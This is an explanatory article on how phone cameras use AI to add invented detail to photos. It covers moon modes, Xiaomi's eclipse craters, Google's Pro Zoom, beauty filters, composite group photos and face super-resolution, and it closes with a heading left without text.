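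Samsung denied the accusation on 14 March. In a statement to PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI*, it said that its software "does not apply any image overlaying to the photo". The next day, Samsung (2023) published a longer account, much of it translated from a Korean post of the year before. The account centres on Scene Optimizer, a feature that identifies what is in front of the camera and adjusts the photo to suit. According to Samsung, it works on the moon in these steps:

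1. A deep learning model looks for the moon and marks the area it occupies with a box. Samsung trained it on moons from crescent to full, as seen from Earth. It does not work if clouds cover the moon, or on a picture of the far side.
2. The phone lowers the brightness so that the moon doesn't turn into a white disc. This also darkens the sky, so an early-evening photo shows a darker sky than the user saw.
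3. A feature called Zoom Lock steadies the view.
4. When the user presses the button, Scene Optimizer checks again whether it should apply its "detail enhancement engine".
5. The camera takes more than ten pictures and merges them to reduce noise.
6. The detail enhancement engine, which also uses deep learning, removes the remaining noise and enhances the details further.

Some of the improvement is therefore real. The sunlit moon is far brighter than the night sky, so a camera that sets its exposure for the whole scene records a white disc, without even the features its lens can resolve. Input got this result when it turned Scene Optimizer off. But better exposure and less noise don't explain craters on a blurred image, so the invented detail must come mainly from the last step.

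That is also the step Samsung describes least. The Zimbabwe Independent's *Samsung caught faking zoom photos of the Moon*, a reprint of an analysis by James Vincent and Jon Porter for The Verge, notes that the Korean post said only that the engine would "maximize the details of the moon". Vincent and Porter would have accepted a process that enlarged blurry but real detail. They called the photos fake because the Reddit tests showed the phone adding detail the camera hadn't captured.

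Samsung's denial is compatible with the use of a trained model. A network contains no picture of the moon to find in the app's files, but its internal settings can hold much the same information after training. Weinbach, quoted in 9to5Google's *Samsung’s moon photos aren’t completely fake*, attributed the result to an upscaler that "knows too much". His failure to find stored pictures, the close match with the Sony photo and Samsung's references to deep learning all support this explanation. It is still an inference, because Samsung has not published the model or its training images.

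Samsung ended its account by promising to reduce "potential confusion" between the real moon and an image of the moon. Samsung (2024) repeated the promise a year later. Keeping the promise would make the blurred-moon experiment harder to repeat, but would not reduce the detail the phone adds to photos of the real moon.

### Does it matter if the craters are real?

The usual defence of these photos is that the added detail is accurate. The moon is tidally locked, so it always shows us nearly the same face, and a model that has learned this face can put the right craters in the right places. TechRadar's *Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra shoots for the moon and fakes the landing* makes the case most plainly: "The AI can add details, and they'll be perfect". Its author, Philip Berne, had worked for Samsung's public relations team until 2017. He tried and failed to reproduce the Reddit experiment, but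 thought his argument would hold even if its result was correct.

For an ordinary full moon on a clear night, the defence is largely right. The photo may show the moon's surface more accurately than the blur the camera recorded. The craters are still invented, but they are unlikely to mislead anyone about the moon.

Berne did not want phones to add detail to anything closer to Earth. Pixel Envy's *Moon Zoom Questions* called adding detail to moon photos untruthful but not very harmful, and said the bigger concern was that makers might extend the practice to other subjects. Unlike the moon, most subjects look different from one photo to the next.

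Even the moon's appearance varies more than the defence implies. Besides libration, the angle of sunlight changes how its craters look. Near the line between day and night, a low sun fills them with shadow, while at full moon they have almost none. Samsung included different phases in its training images, so a well-trained model might handle this, but it would have to infer the lighting correctly from a blurred picture.

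The moon's surface rarely changes enough for the difference to show in a phone photo. Full Fact's *Viral video appearing to show SpaceX rocket hitting moon is fake* notes that a SpaceX rocket hit the moon in 2026 and that South Korea's space agency released images of the aftermath. A model trained on older photos would not show the new crater. But rocket stages leave craters tens of metres wide, and the S23 Ultra can't resolve anything smaller than about 46 kilometres, so a photo without invented detail would not show it either.

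Objects in front of the moon are a more serious problem. An airliner 60 metres long, passing 30 kilometres away, would span about a fifth of the moon's width, enough for the lens to record it as a dark shape. If the phone still identified the disc as the moon, it could add lunar texture to the aircraft, as it did to the grey square, and hide the only thing that distinguished the photo from thousands of others.

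### Craters on the sun

The defence also depends on the phone identifying the moon correctly, which some Xiaomi phones failed to do on 12 August 2026. A total solar eclipse crossed Spain that evening, and in León the moon covered the sun completely for 1 minute and 45 seconds. ESA's *Totality in Leon 12 August 2026* (2026) shows a black disc surrounded by the white streaks of the sun's outer atmosphere. Before and after totality, the moon appeared as a dark bite out of a bright sun.

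People who photographed these partial phases with a Xiaomi 17 Ultra found craters on the bright part of the sun. The phone's "Supermoon" mode had turned on automatically and added lunar surface detail there, so the photos seemed to show one moon passing in front of another.

Digital Camera World's *I can’t stop laughing at these failed viral smartphone eclipse photos* (2026) explains the likely cause. Photographing the sun safely requires a dark filter, which makes the sun look like a dim orange ball. The sun and moon also look almost the same size from Earth. To the phone's software, the filtered sun closely resembled a moon, while the real moon was only a shadow.

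The French site Frandroid compared four phones during the eclipse, using the same solar filter and procedure. Creative Bloq's *This smartphone's solar eclipse fail shows the problem with AI-enhanced photography* reports that only the Xiaomi 17 Ultra added lunar texture. Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra was among the better performers, and the Oppo Find X9 Ultra and Google Pixel 10 Pro XL did not have the problem either. Their normal photos show that these three phones didn't mistake the sun for the moon, but not what they add to the moon at night.

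Other Xiaomi owners posted similar pictures, including one from a Xiaomi 17 Pro, according to Notebookcheck's *Quite embarrassing for Leica* (2026). Estimbre (2026) also described the error as far from isolated in the French report *Bad buzz pour Xiaomi*.

The eclipse rules out ordinary sharpening on these phones even more clearly than the blurred moon did on Samsung's, because the blurred moon began as a picture of craters and the sun has none. The photos don't show whether Xiaomi used a pasted picture or a trained model. Reporters wrote that the phone was "pasting" or "superimposing" a texture, but they were describing how the photos looked and hadn't examined the software. In some photos the craters covered only the visible part of the sun, which would fit either a model or a stored texture trimmed to the bright area.

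Samsung had told Input in 2021 that an overlay would put the wrong textures on misidentified objects. A trained model can make the same mistake, because it also adds what it has learned about whatever object the software identifies. Users who noticed in time turned off Supermoon mode, and the same phones then took normal pictures of the eclipse.

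## What does AI zoom add to distant scenes?

AI zoom adds edges, textures and lettering that a phone's small lens can't capture at long range. Unlike a moon mode, which handles only one object, a general zoom has to work on whatever the user points it at, including signs and buildings that never appeared in the training photos. The best-documented version is Google's, which launched as Pro Res Zoom on the Pixel 10 Pro in August 2025 and had been shortened to Pro Zoom by March 2026.

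### How Pro Zoom works

The Pixel 10 Pro's telephoto camera has 48 megapixels and magnifies 5×. Between 5× and 30×, the phone crops the image and merges bursts of frames. Google describes 30× as the end of the "optical range", but *F2IDiff* (2025), a paper on enlarging phone photos, says that phone optics provide 10× at most.

The generative process begins past 30×. The camera takes several frames and keeps only the part the user has zoomed in on. At 100×, that part is a twentieth of the telephoto frame's width and height. If the finished photo has 12 megapixels, the software has to produce about 100 pixels for each one it starts with.

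| Zoom | Share of the telephoto frame | Sensor pixels available | Output pixels per sensor pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30× | 1/36 | 1,330,000 | 9 |
| 60× | 1/144 | 333,000 | 36 |
| 100× | 1/400 | 120,000 | 100 |

A diffusion model then fills in the difference. Most diffusion models remove noise over many steps, but Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* says this one needs only a single step and runs entirely on the phone. It is also a latent model, so it works on a compressed version of the picture instead of the full grid of pixels. Isaac Reynolds, a product manager for the Pixel camera, told The Verge's Allison Johnson in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera* that an early version took about a minute per photo and that the team cut this to four or five seconds.

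Google says the model uses the captured data to "extrapolate details that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture". Reynolds played down the change, telling Johnson that generative AI "is just a different algorithm with different artifacts". That is true, but the artefacts of older zooms, such as smeared colour and jagged edges, show the viewer that detail is missing. A diffusion model removes those signs, and its own mistakes can look like part of the scene. The novelist John Scalzi, quoted in Six Colors' *When your camera's zoom is an AI illustration* (2025), refused to call the output a photo.

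If the software detects a person, it enhances everything in the picture except them. In Android Authority's *Here are the 20 best and worst 100x zoom photos we took* (2025), this made four pedestrians look like stickers, because the flagpoles and bricks around them were much sharper. This safeguard only works if the phone detects the person, and reviewers' results varied. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* found that most distant faces looked painted, but that a photo of a woman standing closer gained a lot of detail. Ordinary processing might explain the added detail, or the phone might have failed to detect her.

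Finally, the phone saves the enhanced picture, labeled as AI-edited, next to a copy that the diffusion model has not touched. The user can compare the two to see what the model changed, but the second copy isn't a pure sensor record because it has still gone through the rest of the camera's processing.

Boone and Rathi (2026) announced the next generation in *The Pixel 11 series* on 12 August. The Pixel 11 Pro has a larger telephoto sensor and extends the zoom range to 120×, which shrinks the visible part of the scene by another 31%. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* describes the results as usable, especially for social media, but writing too small to make out still turned into "nonsense shapes".

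### Checking the results against a longer lens

A photo of something too far away to see is hard to judge, so for her second article, *Here's how the Pixel's AI zoom compares to a real 100x lens*, Johnson took a Nikon Coolpix P1100 along with a Pixel 10 Pro. The Nikon's zoom lens reaches the equivalent of 3,000 millimetres, so it can match the phone's 100× view without enlarging the image. For each scene, she compared the phone's photos with and without the generative step, then compared them with the Nikon's.

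At Lumen Field, a Seattle stadium about a mile away, the model made the numbers on signs readable and cleaned up the edges. It also garbled some writing and almost erased the metal cladding on the side of the building. At the Starbucks headquarters, a mile farther on, it turned some lamps into windows and distorted the clock on the tower.

The size of the lens helps explain this mixture. PetaPixel's specifications for the Pixel 11 Pro imply a telephoto opening about eight millimetres wide. By the diffraction formula, a lens that size can't separate points less than about 13 centimetres apart from a mile away. The Pixel 10 Pro should do slightly worse, since its sensor is smaller and its lens has the same f-number. Large numerals on a stadium can stay legible with that much blur, but ridges in metal cladding are probably too fine to show up.

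Hot air also caused problems. The Space Needle, photographed from about three miles away, came out with crooked lines, though the Nikon's photo was not much better. Aircraft seen across hot asphalt at Boeing Field were one of the AI's successes, and Johnson thought AI might be the only practical way to correct such distortion. The corrected aircraft looked right, but the haze also affected the Nikon's photo, making it a poor reference for checking whether every detail was accurate.

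The moon is easier to check. The Tom's Guide reviewer photographed it with a Pixel 10 Pro XL and a Unistellar Odyssey Pro, a telescope that costs more than $2,000. Many of the craters in the phone's photo looked convincing but were "not entirely accurate". Johnson's Pixel photo of the moon had a strange, spongy texture that the Nikon photo did not. These photos therefore can't be defended as harmless on the grounds that the invented craters are correct. Another reviewer, in Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is way too good* (2025), thought the pattern on the moon matched what he had seen in real life, but people can see only the moon's large dark and bright areas with the naked eye.

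Even without a long lens, the phone's unenhanced copy provides a partial check. The same reviewer photographed a hotel in Phoenix with a stain on its wall. The stain was visible before enhancement and kept its shape and colour, so it is well supported. A photo of the Domino Sugar sign in Baltimore, one of Android Authority's 20 best and worst, is harder to assess. It shows screws on a pulley and braiding in a rope, neither of which was visible before processing. The braiding may well be correct, since many ropes are braided, but the model might have drawn the same braid on a smooth cable.

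The zoom can also answer questions that don't depend on fine detail. A writer for the retailer Galaxus, on holiday in Crete, wondered whether a shape on a 600-metre mountain was a ruin. The 100× photo showed a tree, which was consistent with the map, where the ruin was behind the hilltop. A tree's outline is much larger than its leaves, so identifying it depended little on detail added by the model.

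### False letters and a broken jet

Some of the earliest samples from the public were among the worst. In August 2025, the Reddit user Dry_Astronomer3210 used a Pixel 10 Pro XL in a Best Buy store to photograph a display of video games at increasing zoom levels. Android Authority's *The first Pixel 10 Pro Res Zoom samples show up online* (2025) reports that Mario looked cleaner at 30×, but at 100× the artwork became sharp-edged blobs without faces and the lettering no longer resembled the English alphabet. According to Notebookcheck, the samples included a 100× view without the enhancement and a photo from closer up, so readers could see what the boxes really looked like.

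PhoneArena noted that Google intended the feature for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks, but thought this did not explain why it had botched parts of the picture instead of making them at least a little clearer. Notebookcheck wrote that Samsung's Galaxy S21 Ultra took poor photos at 100× but kept distant text readable. Even blurred letters can be informative, because a reader can compare them with the words they might be. If the phone replaces them with sharp but false letters, the reader loses that information unless they also have the blurred copy.

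The model can also distort detail the camera had recorded. In one of Android Authority's photos, a Pepsi logo on a digital billboard was pixelated but roughly correct before processing, and warped afterwards. The name of a ship, Spirit of Baltimore, came out looking more like Cyrillic. Icons on a signpost turned into what looked like a bear on a bicycle.

The best-known failure is a passenger jet that a CNET reviewer photographed at 100×. The enhanced version has very thin wings, a nose that seems stuck on, and a right engine that isn't attached to the wing. Notebookcheck shows the enhanced version beside the original. The same mode doesn't fail on all aircraft, since Johnson's photo of one at Boeing Field came out well. She was fairly close to the plane, which may have given the model more detail to work from.

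### Why some mistakes are easier to see

People notice a mistake when they know what the correct version should look like. The alphabet has only a few dozen shapes, and a misplaced stroke produces either a different letter or no letter at all. Hu and colleagues point out that people see errors in text at once because the errors are discrete and change the meaning. Machines have similarly strict rules. An engine has to be attached to something, and a jet's two wings should match.

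Faces are less rigid, but people are very good at telling them apart. In Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025), Robert Triggs used a diffusion model to enlarge a small AI-generated picture of a person threefold. He did this eight times with the same settings and got eight slightly different people, with changes to the eyes, eyebrows and hairline.

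If he had enlarged a tree, the leaves would presumably have varied too, but hardly anyone would have noticed. People don't remember where each leaf was, and any arrangement with about the right size, colour and density looks like the same tree. A model can therefore get most of the leaves wrong without an obvious error. The mistake matters only if someone relies on the texture, for instance to identify a plant or look for a crack in a wall.

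Ryou and colleagues found some support for this difference. On their question-based measure, scores for objects, scene and text agreed better with people's ratings of hallucination than scores for colours, edges and textures did. Combining both kinds of question gave the closest agreement, so people did not ignore texture altogether.

Praise for fur and feathers in AI-zoomed photos is hard to interpret because the detail may be real or invented. Google advises staying between about 30× and 60× for wildlife, and Triggs suggests that fur is hard to fake convincingly, but the Tom's Guide reviewer thought animals showed the biggest improvement, citing a pigeon's neck and a squirrel's ear. The pigeon was only about 25 feet away. At that distance the lens can separate points roughly a millimetre apart, so much of the feather pattern could be real. If the bird were on a far shore, equally crisp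 feathers would be mostly invented, yet the photo might look just as good.

Another Android Authority comparison credited a Pixel with accurately showing the slight roughness of a ship's paint, which an iPhone 17 Pro had rendered smooth. Two phone photos aren't enough to establish which phone was right, but the Pixel's version has some further support because the roughness also appeared at 20×, where Pro Zoom does not operate.

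### Other makers' versions

Oppo's AI Telescope Zoom, used on the OnePlus 13 and Oppo's Find X8 series, filled in missing detail before Google's Pixel 10 Pro appeared. Vivo's X300 Pro reaches 100×, "heavily assisted by AI tuning", according to PhoneArena's *Vivo X300 Pro vs Pixel 10 Pro XL*. Honor's Magic 8 Pro offers generative enhancement from 30×, as the Pixels do. Android Central's *Google Pixel 11 Pro camera review* found the added detail on the Honor and the Pixels mostly believable at moderate distances. The Honor did better than the Pixel 11 Pro because its larger telephoto sensor recorded more detail to begin with, though the two were closer at 120×.

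In July 2026, a photo spread on social media in which a Huawei phone had apparently given a twin-engine jet the features of a bird. PC Format's *Smartfon Huawei zmienił samolot w ptaka* (2026) gives aggressive reconstruction of detail as the most likely cause, but has very little evidence. Its only source for the photo is one post on X, from a user who may not have taken it. The phone model, zoom level and distance are unknown, the upload had removed the camera data, and Huawei had not commented. An AI model could plausibly make this mistake, since a distant jet and a gliding bird form similar small, dark shapes on a sensor. Unlike the CNET jet, this photo has no original beside it to show what the camera recorded.

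Samsung may be preparing its own AI zoom feature. Simons and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Samsung could follow Pixel’s Pro Zoom with new AI-powered Zoom enhancer*, found an unreleased one in a test version of Samsung's Gallery app. They could open its settings page but could not use the feature. A warning on the page reads "AI-generated details may differ from the actual scene". According to the page, Samsung will process the image but not store it. The feature also does not work if the user has restricted AI processing to the phone. Both details suggest the model runs in the cloud.

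Zoom enhancer would process photos later than Pro Zoom does, because it appears to work on pictures already in the gallery. The user would start with an ordinary photo and decide whether to enhance it, though the code suggests that the app could recommend suitable pictures. Samsung's Remaster tool already uses generative AI on photos taken at 30× or more. Zoom enhancer was still unfinished in November 2026 and might never be released.

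### How often does AI zoom get things wrong?

The published samples can't show how often AI zoom adds false detail to distant scenes. One malformed jet proves that the failure can happen, but people may have taken many good photos of jets and never posted them. Reviewers often choose their best or worst pictures, and Google chooses the ones in its advertising. Most samples also lack a reliable reference, so people count visible failures but miss plausible mistakes in leaves or brickwork.

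Even a careful reviewer would need many more photos. The Tom's Guide reviewer photographed about a dozen signs. Suppose that 12 randomly chosen signs had all come out perfectly, which is better than what happened, since some of the smaller words failed. If the true failure rate were 22%, the chance of such a run would be

$$(1-0.22)^{12} \approx 0.05$$

A perfect dozen would therefore leave any failure rate up to about 22% reasonably possible.

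Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of generative zoom on a phone that people can buy. The test would need a large set of scenes chosen in advance and a reference photo of each taken with a long lens. Comparing the phone's two copies of each photo would then show whether the generative model introduced an error or the error was already there.

The nearest substitute is a test of research models by Hu and colleagues. They used 847 pairs of real photos, each pair showing the same scene in low and high resolution. They enlarged the low-resolution photos with the models, ran text-reading software on the results and compared its readings with the real words. They report precision (the share of readings that were correct) and recall (the share of real words read correctly), which together give the number of right and wrong readings per 100 words in the scenes.

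| Method | Correct readings | Wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain interpolation | 22 | 10 |
| PiSA-SR, a single-step diffusion model | 41 | 34 |
| SUPIR, a multi-step diffusion model | 37 | 45 |
| TeReDiff, a diffusion model designed for text | 42 | 37 |
| TeReDiff with doubtful text left blurred | 42 | 17 |

The diffusion models made many more words readable, but wrong readings increased proportionally more than correct ones. PiSA-SR nearly doubled the correct readings and more than tripled the wrong ones. Some errors may come from the reading software, though every method was tested with the same software. Results were worst for small text, and only 15% of the readings from TeReDiff's pictures were correct for the smallest quarter of the text.

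Phones don't use these models. *F2IDiff* also found that PiSA-SR and another single-step model hallucinated excessively on real-world photos, but a phone maker can train its model for one particular lens and sensor. Results from Hu and colleagues' larger training collection suggest how much such training could help. One diffusion model got 23% of the pieces of text right when it enlarged pictures degraded in the way it had been trained to handle, but only 14% when the degradation was of a different kind.

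## How do phone cameras change faces?

Phones can change a face in four ways. Noise reduction removes skin texture as a side effect, while a beauty filter removes it on purpose and may also reshape the face. Group-photo software puts a face from one frame into another. Super-resolution rebuilds a small or blurred face and can invent parts of it. Google's AI zoom does not apply super-resolution to people it detects.

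### Smoothing from noise reduction

In September 2018, owners of Apple's new iPhone XS complained that its front camera made their skin look unnaturally smooth. Many suspected a hidden beauty filter, and people called the controversy "Beautygate". One owner, quoted in PetaPixel's *‘Beautygate’* (2018), posted two selfies and said that the phone changed her skin tone when it recognised a face.

Lux, the company behind the camera app Halide, tested the iPhone XS and concluded that it had no beauty filter. In its tests, reported in *iPhone XS* (2018), a lemon and a sheet of coarse paper came out just as smooth as faces did, whereas a beauty filter would have left the lemon unchanged. Lux attributed the smoothness to two other causes. The iPhone XS used shorter exposures than the iPhone X, in one scene 1/120 of a second instead of 1/60, so each frame gathered less light and contained more noise.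 The stronger noise reduction this required also removed fine skin texture. The way the phone merged frames also darkened highlights and brightened shadows, which lowered the contrast on skin and made it look softer even where the detail survived.

Apple gave The Verge a different explanation in October, according to PetaPixel's *Apple Admits iPhone ‘Beautygate’ is a Camera Bug* (2018). Its Smart HDR software merges frames taken at different exposures and uses one as the base. For selfies, it sometimes used a long exposure as the base instead of a short one. The front camera had no optical stabilisation, so hand movement blurred that frame. Apple called this a bug and fixed it in iOS 12.1.

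The lemon test is also consistent with Apple's explanation, because a blurred base frame would soften a lemon as much as a cheek. Both causes may have contributed. The test isn't evidence for or against the complaint about skin tone, because a phone could adjust colour or exposure for faces without smoothing them. Under either explanation, the smoothing removed real texture without adding invented detail.

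### Beauty filters and their defaults

A beauty filter first locates the face and its main features. It then blurs the skin, which removes detail, while keeping the eyes, lips and hairline sharp. Some filters also warp the picture, moving pixels to enlarge the eyes or narrow the jaw. Others paint on make-up that was not in the scene, although it comes from the filter's design and not from a model's guess about missing detail.

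People can like the effect of smoothing without noticing it. In the experiments in *Your face looks the same as before, only prettier*, participants reliably noticed a change only at full strength, but they already tended to pick the smoothed face as more beautiful at 30%. The method may explain part of this gap, because asking people to choose between two faces can reveal weaker impressions than asking them whether anything has changed. The filter in *What is beautiful is still good* (2024) raised attractiveness ratings by a median of one point on a seven-point scale. No face scored lower with the filter, and faces with low initial ratings gained the most.

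There is little firm evidence about which makers shipped phones with smoothing switched on. Neowin's *Selfie retouching will be turned off on the Pixel 4a and 5* states that filters were on by default in most phones in 2020. T3's *Google Pixel 5 does huge U-turn on THIS popular Pixel 4 feature* describes default retouching as a feature of Google's Pixel 4. Google's announcement doesn't confirm this. It says that filters are sometimes on by default in "our photo apps", where "our" seems to mean everyone's, not just Google's.

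Sources often mention Samsung's filters, but the evidence doesn't establish whether they were on by default. The Verge, quoted in The Loop's *iOS 12.1 will improve selfie quality on the iPhone XS and XR* (2018), wrote of "Samsung-style beautification filters" and added that Apple had always denied using such filters. Trusted Reviews said of Samsung only that it used the word "beauty" for them.

Google announced in *More controls and transparency for your selfies* that the Pixel 4a, Pixel 4a (5G) and Pixel 5 would offer face retouching but leave it off by default. It also recommended that camera apps show clearly when retouching is on and keep it off once it is turned off. Google dropped the word "beautification" and replaced the sparkles on the icon with an editing pen.

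Google's stated reason was that filters can harm people's mental wellbeing if they don't know an app has applied one. Google's *Finding Wellbeing in Filters and Selfies* (2020) says the company ran several studies in four countries and consulted experts in child and mental health. In these studies, 80% of parents said they worried about filters, and two-thirds of teenagers said peers had bullied them over how they looked in selfies. Google published no sample sizes with these figures, and neither figure measures the effect of filters. The first measures only parents' worry, and teenagers can be bullied over unfiltered selfies too.

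Google also cited a US professional body for facial plastic surgeons, which reported that 72% of its members had seen patients in 2019 who wanted surgery to look better in selfies. This suggests that selfies affect how some people see their own faces, but it doesn't separate the effect of filters from the effect of selfies in general.

To test whether smoothing changes how people feel about their appearance, researchers could give some people a phone with smoothing on and others the same phone with it off, then compare their responses. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Studies of selfie editing are a poor substitute because people who edit a selfie know they have changed it. *Digital selfie editing shows sex specific associations between processing biases*, for example, looks for links between editing and life satisfaction. Such a link could arise because editing makes people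 less satisfied, or because dissatisfied people edit more.

### Faces from different moments

Good group photos are hard to take because one blink can spoil them. If each person looks presentable 70% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that six people all do so in the same frame is

$$0.7^6 \approx 0.12$$

For twelve people, it is about 1.4%.

Google's Best Take, available since the Pixel 8, combines several photos into one. The user takes them within ten seconds and opens one in Google Photos. According to Google's *Look Your Best in Photos with Pixel Auto Best Take*, the user can then tap each person's face and choose a different expression, which the software blends into the picture.

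The Pixel 10 introduced Auto Best Take, an automatic version of Best Take. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, it starts when the phone detects a group and analyses up to 150 frames in several seconds. If everyone looks good in one frame, the phone can use that frame. Otherwise, it combines frames from several moments into what Thompson (2025), in *5 features for taking perfect group photos with Pixel 10*, calls a "composite photo".

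A composite combines real faces recorded at different times, so it shows a moment that never happened. The software rearranges what the sensor recorded and doesn't need to invent anything, except perhaps around the joins, where a head that has moved may leave a strip of background to fill in. This hardly matters for a family Christmas card, but it matters more if someone wants to know how people reacted to each other. For example, a composite could show a man smiling while the woman beside him bursts into tears, even though he had stopped smiling several seconds earlier.

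Phones can also change a face by combining photos taken at the same moment. Face Unblur, which Google introduced with the Pixel 6, takes one photo with the main camera and another with the ultra-wide camera simultaneously, and merges them if the face is blurred, as BGR's *5 Hidden Google Pixel Features That Can Make Your Photos Even Better* explains. The person's expression is therefore the one they had when the photo was taken. Add Me mixes moments even more than Best Take does, by merging two pictures taken one after the other so that the photographer can appear in the group.

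Auto Best Take may rarely make composites. Android Authority's *I've had the Pixel 10 for 10 months* reports that its reviewer had taken over 4,000 photos and videos with the phone without getting one that was clearly a composite, and that none of the reviewer's colleagues had seen one either. Google later added a separate switch for the feature. With it on, the reviewer took pairs of photos of a couple, and a few times the phone saved a third photo that the reviewer did not remember taking.

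In one of these extra photos, the husband's head was at a different angle from the first shot and the reviewer's smile was narrower than in the second. The phone might have merged frames that it had not saved separately or kept one extra frame, and even someone who had posed for the picture couldn't tell which. Its provenance record described it as an ordinary camera photo, although photos made manually with Best Take are marked as edited.

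### Faces rebuilt by super-resolution

Super-resolution is the only one of the four processes that routinely has to guess what a face looked like. Masud and colleagues show an enlarged face in which the direction of the gaze and the shape of the mouth and teeth have changed. In another example, a brown eye has turned green.

The green eye came from Real-ESRGAN, a publicly available model that Masud and colleagues used to enlarge photos fourfold. Its developers first trained it with a reconstruction loss, then trained it further with an adversarial loss to make its output more realistic. Masud and colleagues found that the eye was brown after the first stage and green after the second, so the training for realism changed the colour. These examples also come from research models, not from a phone on sale.

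A stranger can't spot this kind of error, because green eyes are as believable as brown ones. The same is true of many small features. *HDRFace* (2026), which presents a new method for restoring faces, reports that fringes, earrings, the corners of the eyes and the alignment of teeth can still come out wrong even when the face as a whole resembles the right person. It suggests generating several versions and using the differences between them to judge which parts are reliable.

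Image-quality scores don't reliably show whether a processed face still looks like the same person. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that models tuned to score well may distort a person's identity, and that the version with the best score is not always the one that recognition software handles best. Image quality and recognition can still improve together, since the paper's own method did better on both than the methods it was compared with.

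### Can people and software still recognise the face?

People have not found sharper faces much easier to recognise. *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?* (2022) describes an experiment with photos of 30 celebrities, shrunk to 20 or 32 pixels across. The researchers enlarged each photo eightfold, once by plain interpolation and once with a neural network. They asked 135 volunteers to name the faces and kept the answers of 126, excluding those who left most answers blank or made jokes. Each volunteer saw half the celebrities in one form and half in the other.

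The network's faces looked much better than the blurry versions but were not considerably easier to recognize, and in some cases the blurry versions were easier. The result is less precise than it would be with an even split, because 96 volunteers completed one version of the survey and only 30 completed the other. The volunteers also had to name celebrities from memory, which is a different task from matching two photos of a stranger, as police and border officers usually have to do.

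For face recognition software, the results depend on how bad the original photo was. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, built line-ups from a collection of 491,414 photos of 10,575 people. Each line-up contained one photo of the person they were looking for and five of the most similar photos of other people. They then used one AI tool to turn each head in the line-up photos towards the camera and another, CodeFormer, to restore facial detail. The table gives the percentage of line-ups in which two recognition systems picked the right person.

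| Treatment of the line-up photos | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| Head turned | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| Head turned, then detail restored | 77.8% | 68.7% |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from turning the head in the image, which no phone does by default. Restoring the detail afterwards lowered ArcFace's accuracy by another 2.6 percentage points but recovered 10 points for FaceNet, so restoration can help one system and hinder another. ArcFace's accuracy rose to 92.8% when Norman and Farid treated only the line-ups that a separate program predicted would fail.

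Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, found a much larger benefit. They damaged photos of 3,000 people with blur, noise, heavy compression and other faults, then repaired them with a diffusion model. ArcFace's accuracy rose from 29.1% to 84.5%. ArcFace had failed on most of the damaged photos, so the repair could spoil few correct matches, whereas Norman and Farid started with photos that software could mostly match already.

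The size of the gain is uncertain, though. Every percentage Ugail and colleagues give for each type of damage equals a whole number out of 21, which suggests that this breakdown used 21 photos per type, not thousands. Dubai Police funded the work and employs several of the coauthors.

Beauty filters do little harm to recognition software unless they change the shape of the face. Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework*, applied 125 filters from Instagram, Snapchat and the Chinese apps Meitu and Pitu to photos of 500 men and 500 women. They measured how well software could still separate pairs of photos of the same person from pairs of different people:

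$$d' = \frac{\bar X_1 - \bar X_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

$\bar X_1$ is the average similarity score for the same person, $\bar X_2$ is the average for different people, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of those scores. A higher $d'$ means fewer mistakes. Without a filter, $d'$ was 12.66. It averaged 12.06 with the five mildest Instagram filters, which mainly changed colours, and 4.59 with the five worst, which all distorted the face heavily. Meitu's five worst filters averaged 8.69. Ozturk and colleagues found no clear difference between men and women.

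If the scores followed bell curves of equal width and the software accepted only one in 10,000 pairs of different people, it would reject about 19% of genuine matches at a $d'$ of 4.59 and almost none at 8.69. *OpenFilter* (2022) also found that beauty filters generally did not impair recognition, although the low resolution of its photos hid some of the skin smoothing.

Both studies concern social-media filters, not camera defaults. Ozturk and colleagues avoided smartphone photos so that the camera's processing could not affect the results. Neither study shows how well people recognise filtered faces. The nearest evidence is a make-up experiment by Ueda and Koyama, cited in the celebrity study. Light make-up made faces slightly easier to recognise, while heavy make-up made them harder to recognise.

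### Unequal effects across skin colour and age

When a face is too small to show its features clearly, a model relies more on the faces it saw in training. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, tested what happens if most of those faces are white. They trained five face-enlarging methods on about 20,000 photos, over 80% of them labelled white, and again on about 87,000 photos spread almost evenly across seven race labels. The test set had 1,400 faces, 200 per label, which were shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels and then enlarged to 128 by 128.

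When trained mostly on white faces, the methods gave many Black people considerably lighter skin. They also failed to restore bindis and headscarves. Software assigned a different race label to 68% of the faces restored by DDRM, a diffusion method, after this training, and to 36% after balanced training. The rates for another method, Posterior Sampling, differed much less, at 33% and 31%. Even after balanced training, none of the five methods treated all groups equally by the study's statistical tests.

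The balanced collection was also more than four times larger, so some of the improvement may have come from its size. But the methods restored white faces well even after training on the smaller collection, which suggests that the main problem was its lack of non-white faces.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues then averaged many faces, shrank the result to 4 by 4 pixels, which left almost no facial detail, and had three of the methods enlarge it repeatedly. When trained mostly on white faces, the methods produced almost only white faces. Balanced training data didn't always remove the skew. One method, PULSE, then produced no white faces and almost only faces labelled as Southeast Asian or Latino.

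These inputs are far smaller than a typical phone portrait, and phones use different models, so the percentages don't apply to phone cameras. A distant face in a zoomed photo comes closest to these conditions.

Age has received less attention. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (2024) compared how well leading methods restored synthetic faces in four groups divided by age and ethnicity. It found bias that was missed by an older test, which checks only whether faces from each group are equally likely to stay in that group after restoration.

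## Can a photo with invented detail serve as evidence?

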